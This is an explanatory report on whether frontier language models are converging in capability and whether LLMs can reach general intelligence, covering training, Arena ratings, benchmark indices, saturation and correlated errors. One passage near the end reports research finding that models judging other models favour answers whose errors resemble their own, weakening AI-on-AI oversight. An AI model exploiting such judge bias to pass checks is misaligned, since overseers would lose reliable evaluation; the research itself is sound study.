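# Are the leading language models converging, and can they lead to artificial general intelligence?

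## How large language models are built, and the three claims in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. LLMs run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they now also write software and carry out long office tasks. Some of their makers hold that LLMs have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with about as broad a range of abilities as a human, or soon will. Sceptics respond with three claims: the leading chatbots have become roughly interchangeable, nobody agrees on what AGI is, and LLMs cannot lead to AGI because they cannot learn a new task from a few examples as people do. Judging these claims requires knowing how an LLM is built and what stays fixed once people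 use it.

### How developers make a model

An LLM takes in and produces tokens, which are short chunks of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Many developers set the vocabulary of tokens by counting. They start with single characters, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merge that pair into a new unit, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. In English, "t" and "h" merge early and "th" and "e" soon after, while an unusual surname stays split into several tokens.

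The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine how it predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the weights start out random. A training program feeds the network text from the web, books and computer code, and at each position the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then computes a penalty, the loss:

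$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the set of all the weights, and x_t is the actual token at position t. Suppose the text runs "She put the kettle on the" and the next token is "stove". If the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.2, that position adds 1.61 to the loss (using natural logarithms); a probability of 0.5 would have added only 0.69. The program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight a tiny step that way, and repeats the process on more text. The network learns a good deal of grammar and geography without anyone writing them in, because both help it predict the next token.

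After pretraining, a network continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper. To make it more useful, developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model is trained to predict which answer people prefer, and its scores serve as a reward for adjusting the first model's weights.

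More recently, developers have relied on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, a program rather than a person grades each one, and training makes the kinds of token sequences that led to a pass more likely. This stage produced reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in 2024. All of this training changes the model's weights and happens before the public release.

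### Fixed weights and the context window

Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after release, for several reasons. All customers share one set of weights, so a change made for one would affect the others. Training takes far more computation than answering, and training a network on something new can make it lose older abilities. A company that has spent weeks on safety tests also wants to sell the model it tested. Developers therefore save their improvements for a new release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of that month's releases, gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Its knowledge was already five months out of date at release, and the gap will grow for as long as the model is on sale.

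Anything newer than its training data has to reach the model as text. The context window is the text a model can consider at one time: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has added, and the model's own output. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a window of 1 million tokens, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. By the usual rule of thumb, a token is three quarters of an English word, so the window holds about 750,000 words, or several long novels.

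A language model can follow a new rule during a conversation without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a firm may have a rule to quote every price before tax and put the word "net" after it. An employee asks a chatbot to draft an offer, and the draft gives a price with tax included. After the employee types the rule, the next draft says "100 euros net", and so does every later draft in that conversation. The rule takes up a couple of dozen tokens in the context window, which the model processes each time it computes its next token, and this makes "net" the likely word after a price. The rule has no effect on a colleague's conversation with the same model. When the employee opens a new conversation, prices include tax again, unless the chatbot's software saved the rule as a note and pastes it into the new context window.

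It is debatable whether the model learned the rule. Its output changed after a single instruction, much as a new employee's work would, but the employee would still retain the rule next week and the model would not. Much of the dispute over LLMs and AGI is about which of those two facts matters more.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, so anyone can give different models the same test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models from all the main developers, combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. One benchmark has 1,000 questions that test reasoning and knowledge. Another has 70 scientific research tasks that the model must carry out on a command line, and a coding benchmark is marked by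 whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change. The questions or the answers are private for 60 percent of the index. This precaution matters because test questions on the open web can end up in pretraining text, and a high score may then reflect recall.

Benchmarks only partly predict what people do with models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* looked at 19 kinds of business department and compared how much better GPT-5.6 did than GPT-5.5 on test tasks from each department's line of work with how much the department's share of requests to the strongest models then grew. The correlation was 0.34, so the benchmark gains account for about 12 percent (0.34 squared) of the variation in growth between departments, though this figure is rough because there are only 19 data points.

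A model by itself only turns text into text, so the command-line research tasks also need a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. The harness puts the task and a description of the available tools into the context window. The model outputs a request, for instance to run a program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the result to the window, the model outputs its next request, and the loop continues until the job is finished or the harness stops it. A model in such a loop is called an agent. Harnesses can also run several agents at once. With Carbon, Google previewed a feature called /swarm, which creates a team of agents from one instruction. According to International Business Times Australia, Carbon can design and review the code while other agents build and test the parts. A score on this kind of task therefore measures the model and the harness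 together.

### The current models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so the set of frontier models changes as new ones are released. On 13 October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Argon as Google's latest frontier model. Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon, its stronger successor.

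Three American companies lead, and all three replaced their flagship models in November 2026. Anthropic went first, on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Carbon followed on 10 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" and presents the cheaper Sol as the model for everyday work.

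Google's lineup is the hardest to rank. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) calls Carbon its most powerful model and Gemini 4 Neon its newest. But Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports Google as saying that Neon matched or exceeded Carbon in overall quality in initial tests, at three times the speed. This report treats Carbon as the flagship because Google calls it the most powerful.

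Meta (Muse Wonder) and xAI (Grok 4.7) are behind these three. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November), Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Z.ai (GLM-5.3) and DeepSeek (V4.1 Flash). Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models' weights private and sell access to the models.

### The three claims and how they join

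Set out in full, the sceptical argument needs a premise that its short form leaves unspoken:

1. The best models of the leading developers are nearly equal.
2. There is no agreed definition of AGI, so a company's announcement that AGI has arrived proves little.
3. LLMs cannot learn a new task from a few examples as people do.
4. Anything that deserves the name AGI must be able to learn in that way.
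5. Therefore LLMs are no route to AGI.

The conclusion depends on the claim about learning and the unstated premise after it. Near-equality serves as circumstantial evidence. If rivals with enormous budgets and the same basic method all reach the same level, the argument goes, then the method must be close to its limit. The point about definitions rules out the reply that AGI is already here.

The claim that the leading models are nearly equal looks plausible for the top three on the Artificial Analysis index, but not for models further down. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives 65 points to Claude Fable 5.2, 62 to GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 to Gemini 4 Carbon, each at its highest reasoning setting. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that Fable's lead disappears if one lowers its reasoning setting by one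 level. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* puts Muse Wonder at 50 and Grok 4.7 at 34.

People also don't treat the leading models as the same product. On Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 only seventh in the week to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Most of the feedback on Astra that thezvi collected was negative. Users found it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what they wanted. In December, thezvi was still doing most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5 (*AI #197*), although that model scores lower than Astra.

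AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the beginning of an "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that in his opinion AGI had already been reached. The Russian magazine Profile recalls his remark in *OpenAI представила новые модели ИИ GPT-6.2 Astra и GPT-6.2 Sol*, then defines AGI as a hypothetical level of development at which a system has the universal cognitive abilities of a human and can learn, reason and solve problems in any field without narrow tuning beforehand. Someone who accepts that definition and someone who accepts Brockman's verdict may still agree on everything Astra can do. People dispute how much this disagreement matters, because a word can lack an agreed definition and still clearly apply to some things and not to others.

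The claim about learning is the most contested, and impressive feats do not settle it. Anthropic says that during testing its new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If so, they can do very hard things, but a system might do these by drawing on immense training and still be slow to learn a simple thing for which that training did not prepare it. The house rule about prices is evidence on the other side, since the model learned it from one sentence. A sceptic will reply that putting "net" after a price is a trivial rearrangement of skills the model already had. That reply is fair but limited, and it shows that nobody can test the claim without first defining precisely what counts as a new task.

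Even if the leading models were exactly equal, that would not show whether they can learn. Five companies' models could all score 62 and all pick up an unfamiliar board game from ten minutes of play as well as a bright teenager does. One company's model could also be far ahead of the rest and still be unable to learn the game, so a gap between models would not refute the claim that they cannot learn. A sceptic who infers a shared inability to learn from equal scores must also claim that this inability is what makes the models equal. They could instead be equal because companies train on much the same text, read the same research and buy similar chips. Models can also stay level with each other while all of them improve quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than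 three months earlier.

The claim that nobody agrees on what AGI is is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If that claim is true, "LLMs are no route to AGI" has no settled meaning until the sceptic picks a definition, and the unspoken premise already assumes one that requires human-like learning. The magazine's definition lists learning among its requirements, so a system proven unable to learn could not meet it. If AGI is defined by results, such as the ability to do most paid work as well as a competent person, a model with fixed weights could in principle qualify, provided its training and context window covered enough of the work.

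## How close the leading models' scores are

Near-equality is a claim about a single date, while convergence is a claim about a trend. Capability levels converge when the gap between the best model and the rest shrinks over time. If $C_1(t)$ is the score of the best model on date $t$, and $C_k(t)$ is the score of the model in $k$th place, the gap is

$$g_k(t) = C_1(t) - C_k(t)$$

and the scores converge, down to place $k$, if $g_k$ falls as the months pass. Every model can improve while this happens, and the models need not be good at the same things. Whoever does the measuring has to choose how far down the ranking to look and which scale to use, and both choices affect the answer.

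### From votes to ratings

The best-known evidence comes from Arena, the site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Its operators turn the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with results. The difference between two ratings, $d$, predicts how often visitors will prefer the higher-rated model:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

How often one model should beat another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Two models with the same rating should each win half the time, and a model with a 400-point lead should win ten votes in eleven.

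In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had a rating of 1,322 and Google's best had 1,117, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). With a gap of 205 points, visitors would have preferred OpenAI's model about three times in four ($1/(1 + 10^{-205/400}) \approx 0.76$). By March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The top four spanned 22 points, down from about 97 in the previous year's report.

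| Comparison on Arena | Gap in points | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| First over fourth, previous year's report | about 97 | 64% |
| Anthropic over DeepSeek (sixth of the six in the report's summary), March 2026 | 79 | 61% |
| Best American over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Anthropic over OpenAI (fourth), March 2026 | 22 | 53% |

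In March 2026, four developers were nearly level on Arena, within 25 points of each other, but the field as a whole was more spread out. The report's summary mentions these four and then lists six ratings, which makes it easy to misread, and many retellings wrongly put all six developers within 25 points. The other two are Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424), so the six span 79 points. Mistral had 1,416, and Meta, which had released little for a year, had 1,335. Anthropic's model would win about 72% of votes against Meta's, which is not far below OpenAI's advantage over Google in 2023.

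Stanford HAI also expresses the gaps as percentages, which mean very little because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. The best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points. The report calls this a lead of 2.7%, because 39 divided by 1,464 is 0.027. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the lead would become 8.4%. If it added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6%. Claude's expected share of the votes would be 56% in every case. The report also gives a 49-point gap as 3.3% in one passage and 3.4% in another, apparently because one calculation divides by the leader's rating and the other by the follower's.

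### The field behind the leaders

A percentage change in a gap is meaningful because a gap has a true zero, the point at which two models win equally often. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used such changes to measure how crowded the top of Arena had become. Their leaderboard snapshots run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 422 models from 59 organisations. Arena rates models separately in 28 categories of question, and the researchers kept the eight with consistent data since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

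Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th in each category, averaged across categories, fell by 53%. The average gap to the 20th model fell by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

A few companies could produce this pattern by filling the top places with near-duplicates of their own models, so Raman and colleagues counted developers as well as models. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, and the number within 200 points grew by a factor of 1.4.

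The top scores on a leaderboard will also move somewhat closer together as entrants are added, even if nothing else changes. Suppose 100 runners are drawn at random from a population and timed, and then 400 are. The tenth-fastest runner will tend to be closer to the fastest in the larger group. If ability follows a bell curve, the expected gap between first and tenth is about 18% smaller in the larger group, and the gap between first and 50th is about 28% smaller. The gaps on Arena have shrunk by more than twice as much, so the longer list of entrants probably explains part of the narrowing, but not most of it.

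Raman and colleagues also found that new flagship models tended to improve more in categories where the developer's previous flagship had trailed the best rival by more. Across 106 flagship replacements by 12 developers, a gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement.

In this comparison, noise in the voting can by itself create the appearance of catching up. If bad luck gives the old model too low a rating, both the gap and the later improvement look too large. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers split 116,257 raw Arena votes into random halves and computed ratings from each half separately. Noise alone produced about 1 point of false improvement for each 10 points of gap, far less than the 4.8 points they had found.

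Raman and colleagues' mathematical model offers a possible reason for the catching up. In the model, developers spend money on different capabilities to win more comparisons against rivals, and each extra unit of spending adds less capability than the one before. For example, if capability equals the natural logarithm of one plus total investment, a leader that has invested 100 units is 0.68 ahead of a follower that has invested 50. After each invests another 100, the gap falls to 0.29, even though the leader has still invested 50 units more. But if the leader always keeps its total at twice the follower's, the gap stays near 0.69. Convergence therefore depends on how much the leader outspends the others, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that it must happen or that competition on leaderboards caused the crowding they observed. They also found that some developers kept distinct strengths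 while the gaps narrowed.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Arena measures what visitors prefer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead draws on benchmarks that check whether a model completed a task correctly, and it leaves out ratings of Arena's kind. Its maker is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and in June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

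$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and publishes a 90% interval around the other scores. But scores shift a little whenever Epoch refits its statistical model to new data, and some of the underlying results come from developers, who may selectively publish favorable ones.

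On this scale, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and models stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's count in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead after GPT-4, at a little over three months.

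That count refers to models, so it includes cases where a company beat its own earlier model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 comes directly after its o1-mini, and its o3-pro directly after its o3. Still, no company has held the top spot for long with a single model. A rival's next release has usually erased the lead, which suggests that the leaders are less than one release apart. The size of that gap depends on how much each release improves.

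Sometimes the lead also changes by too small a margin to show which model is better. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points (interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 (interval 158.2 to 169.2). The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the two models are about equally likely to be ahead.

Other companies were clearly behind. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, has 148.9 points, slightly below GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Yet in March an earlier Grok was second on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, 8 points behind the leader. Whether "the top four have converged" therefore depends on whether one uses Arena or the benchmarks.

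The newest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, also show the top three companies close together, with Meta and xAI well behind. Anthropic led OpenAI by 3 points. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on both that index and a separate one for coding agents. Anthropic's November lead does not show that a gap has opened since then, because Artificial Analysis changed the make-up of the index in between.

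### The lag of open-weight models

Convergence looks weaker between closed models, whose weights developers keep private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. On Arena, the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points in May 2023, according to Stanford HAI. By August 2024 the lead had shrunk to 7 points, which means the closed model would be expected to win 51% of votes between the two. The lead then widened as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released new models, reaching 49 points in March 2026, or an expected 57% of votes.

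Benchmarks show a similar lag. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was slightly longer than the three months Epoch had reported in October 2025.

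*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single trend line is the wrong way to compare open and closed models. Cloutier and Kan's team, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry, divide the history of LLMs into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compare models within each era on benchmarks from that time. At the start of an era, one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. They find that in each era open models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before.

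This is compatible with a persistent lag, because catching up with the model that opened an era is easier than catching up with the current leader, which has improved in the meantime. Three eras are also little evidence for a rule about halving. But the cyclical account fits the Arena figures, where the gap closed and then reopened, better than steady convergence does.

### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ECI formula can be used to show this effect on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles to which Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Under the formula, a model at 145 points should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%, a difference of 24 percentage points. Models at 160 and 165 are also 5 points apart in capability, but they should score about 96% and 98%, which is nearly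 a tie.

In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), whose data end in March 2026, the top five coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions spanned 9.1 points. Anyone who had seen only the coding results would have thought the five models were about equal. These figures are rough, because Amin works alone and relies mostly on scores that developers reported themselves.

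Saturation does not fully explain why the scores are so close. Stanford HAI found as little as 3 points between the top 15 models in tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. Their scores were between 60% and 90%, so many of them still had plenty of room to improve.

Arena can suffer from something like saturation too. If visitors mostly ask questions that every leading model answers well, their votes on those questions will split almost evenly. Suppose two models are equally good on 90% of questions, and one of them wins 80% of the votes on the other 10%. Its overall share is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 points, the same as the gap between first and fourth place in March 2026. Readers can't tell from the rating alone whether a model is slightly better at everything or much better at a few hard things. The same doubt applies to the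 crowding that Raman and colleagues measured, though less so in their "hard prompts" category.

### Tuning to the leaderboard

Developers can also train for the Arena itself. According to Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies could try out or swap variants of a model outside the public record. They also found that some developers had access to more Arena data than others, and that training on such data improved results on tests derived from the Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training to suit the preferences of Arena's voters. Meta was criticized in 2025 for using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard position, and disputed claims that it had also trained on test data.

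Private testing can distort a ranking even if no company trains on the test data. Suppose a company submits ten variants of equal quality, and chance typically shifts each rating by 10 points up or down. On average, the highest-rated one will score about 15 points too high. If the company publishes only that variant, it gains an advantage equal to two thirds of the gap between first and fourth place.

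It is less clear that tuning makes the models look closer. Their ratings may bunch together if all the large developers tune to the same voters, even though their other abilities differ, but if only some developers have the data and the private tests, tuning will push those companies away from the rest. The criticism is a good reason to distrust small differences on Arena, including who is first, but it does not show that the narrowing from 205 points to 22 isn't real. Tuning to Arena's voters also cannot explain the near-ties on the ECI, which contains no Arena ratings.

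### Harder tests and wider gaps

Newer and harder benchmarks often separate the leaders again. One example is Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI tested it and its rivals on Tier 4 with the same harness and maximum reasoning effort. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. Such a test does not stay hard for long. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% at the start of the year, and Fable 5's 88% leaves later models little room to stand out.

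In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported larger gaps between models. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether agents can complete freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the three other models with results scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. On a robotics simulation it scored 64.9%, and the next best model scored 39.4%. On a more established test of operating a computer, the next best model was only about 2 points behind. Anthropic chose which tests to show, and some of the other models are its own earlier ones, so not all of these gaps are between rival companies.

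Models can nearly tie on the indices and still differ widely on hard tests. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score, as the ARC-AGI figures show. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 13 percentage points on Tier 4, but by only 2.4 points on the ECI (161.0 to 158.6). People also design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, which partly explains the wide spreads on them. Narrow spreads on older benchmarks are partly a result of age. Customers benefit from knowing which tasks the difference falls on. A mathematician with Tier 4 problems, for example, would have had good reason to prefer Fable 5 despite the near-tie on the indices.

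### Models that public rankings do not cover

Public rankings may also miss a gap because some developers do not offer their strongest system to everyone. The public can use Anthropic's Fable but not Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the extra safeguards stop Fable from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Tests of Fable therefore do not measure everything the underlying model can do.

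Safeguards can affect the rankings. When Fable 5, the first Fable, refused a question, testers could count the refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 filled in, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. With Opus 4.8 filling in, it came first on the Artificial Analysis index, only 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8 itself. How testers score refusals can therefore matter more than the gap between neighbouring models.

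Any gap that these rankings miss is probably mostly in cybersecurity and biology, because the safeguards target those fields. Fable's public scores on mathematics or office work should be close to what Mythos would get. A company could also have a stronger model that it uses only internally, which public rankings would not show.

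## Whether models with similar scores are interchangeable

Two models can have the same leaderboard score whether they miss the same questions or different ones. Suppose each gets 80 of the same 100 questions right. If both miss the same 20, someone who already uses one gains nothing on this test by adding the other. If they have no misses in common, someone who used both and always knew which answer to trust would get all 100 right.

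People call two models "interchangeable" when they have the same strengths, make the same mistakes, give similar replies to questions with no single right answer, or are easy for customers to swap. They often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. Equal scores don't establish any of the four. For example, one model may be better at code and the other at prose. How easily customers can switch also depends on prices, contracts and software.

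### Relative strengths

Competition can keep two models at the same overall score even when their strengths are very different. Raman and colleagues, whose leaderboard data showed the field getting closer together, illustrate this with two developers and two equally weighted skills, say coding and writing. A developer that invests $x$ units in a skill reaches a capability of $a \ln(1+x)$. For the first developer, $a$ is 1 in coding and ¼ in writing, and for the second these values are swapped. At a suitable cost per unit, each developer invests one unit in its better skill and nothing in the other, and neither can gain by changing its plan. Each then has a capability of 0.69 in its better skill, where its rival has zero. It wins two thirds of the comparisons in that skill and one third in the other, which makes 50% overall.

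The same mathematics also allows the opposite outcome. In another example, two developers with very different aptitudes end up with an almost identical balance of skills. The theory therefore cannot predict which outcome to expect on a real leaderboard.

To find out, Raman and colleagues took each developer's highest-rated model on Arena at each date and split its rating in each category of question into parts:

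$$\theta_{i,k} = \delta + \eta_i + \gamma_k + r_{i,k}$$

Here $\theta_{i,k}$ is the rating of developer $i$ in category $k$, and δ is the overall average. The term $\eta_i$ measures how far the developer is above or below that average across all categories, and $\gamma_k$ measures how high ratings run in the category. The residual $r_{i,k}$ is the remainder, which measures the developer's relative strength or weakness in that category. For example, suppose model A is rated 1,520 in coding and 1,480 in creative writing, and model B is rated 1,440 in both. A's residual is +10 in coding and −10 in writing, and B's is the reverse, so B is relatively strong at writing even though A is rated higher there.

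Of 104 pairs of developer and category, 29 had a residual with the same sign in every quarter. If each quarter's sign were a coin toss, even one such pair would be unlikely over the two and a half years. The quarters are not independent, since one model can stay a developer's best for several of them, but the pattern is still hard to explain by chance. For instance, Anthropic was always relatively weak in the English category, and the Canadian company Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing.

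Some developers' models also had similar strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long queries. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong at creative writing and long conversations, and weaker at coding and mathematics. Of the three companies that now lead, OpenAI and Anthropic had models with similar profiles, while Google's differed.

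Raman and colleagues also tested whether all developers share one profile. They compared the residuals of each pair of developers using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern of strengths and −1 if they have opposite patterns. The average was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they shuffled the residuals at random between developers, so they concluded that there was little sign of a common profile. This is weak evidence, because the method subtracts each category's average before the comparison, which removes any strength that all developers share and forces the average similarity close to zero. If every developer had focused its models on coding to the same degree, the test would have missed it.

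The size of the residuals is more informative because it shows how much developers differ in their strengths. The residuals first grew and then shrank. They shrank both among the 14 developers present throughout and in the full set, so the best models have recently become more alike in what they are good at. Part of the decline may only reflect that voters struggle to tell good answers apart, which would shrink every difference between ratings.

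### Shared mistakes

Two models with the same strengths can still miss different questions, but when both miss the same question, they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among each question's three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

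People who miss the same question will agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of people who miss a question choose one wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two strangers who both miss it will then agree 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). The 60% figure shows that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but it does not show that models are more alike than people are, because there are no wrong answers from people to compare.

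In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Having the same maker adds only 2 percentage points. More accurate models therefore make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong for the same answer.

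Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Its basic form is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree if their errors were unrelated. In the simplest version, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. For two models that score 80%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The 100-question test then gives these values:

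| Questions that both models miss | Share on which they agree | κ | Perfect chooser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.38 | 90% |
| 4 (unrelated errors) | 68% | 0 | 96% |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 | 100% |

Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to every option, not just the option it chose. They applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models had more similar errors. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

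This overlap causes problems for anyone who uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave better marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct against 41%.

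Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that models from different companies share errors, but the extent varies greatly with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the errors of Google's Gemini models with each other (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Across all pairs of the six frontier judges, the average was 0.44, so by the usual formula their six votes carry about as much information as 1.9 independent votes (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44)). Someone who wants a second opinion may therefore learn more from a weaker model than from another frontier model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also found no clear sign, after adjusting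 for capability, that models of one family share more errors than models of different families.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event increases every forecaster's error. Two forecasters who always gave the same probabilities would have a correlation of 1, even if those probabilities were reasonable.

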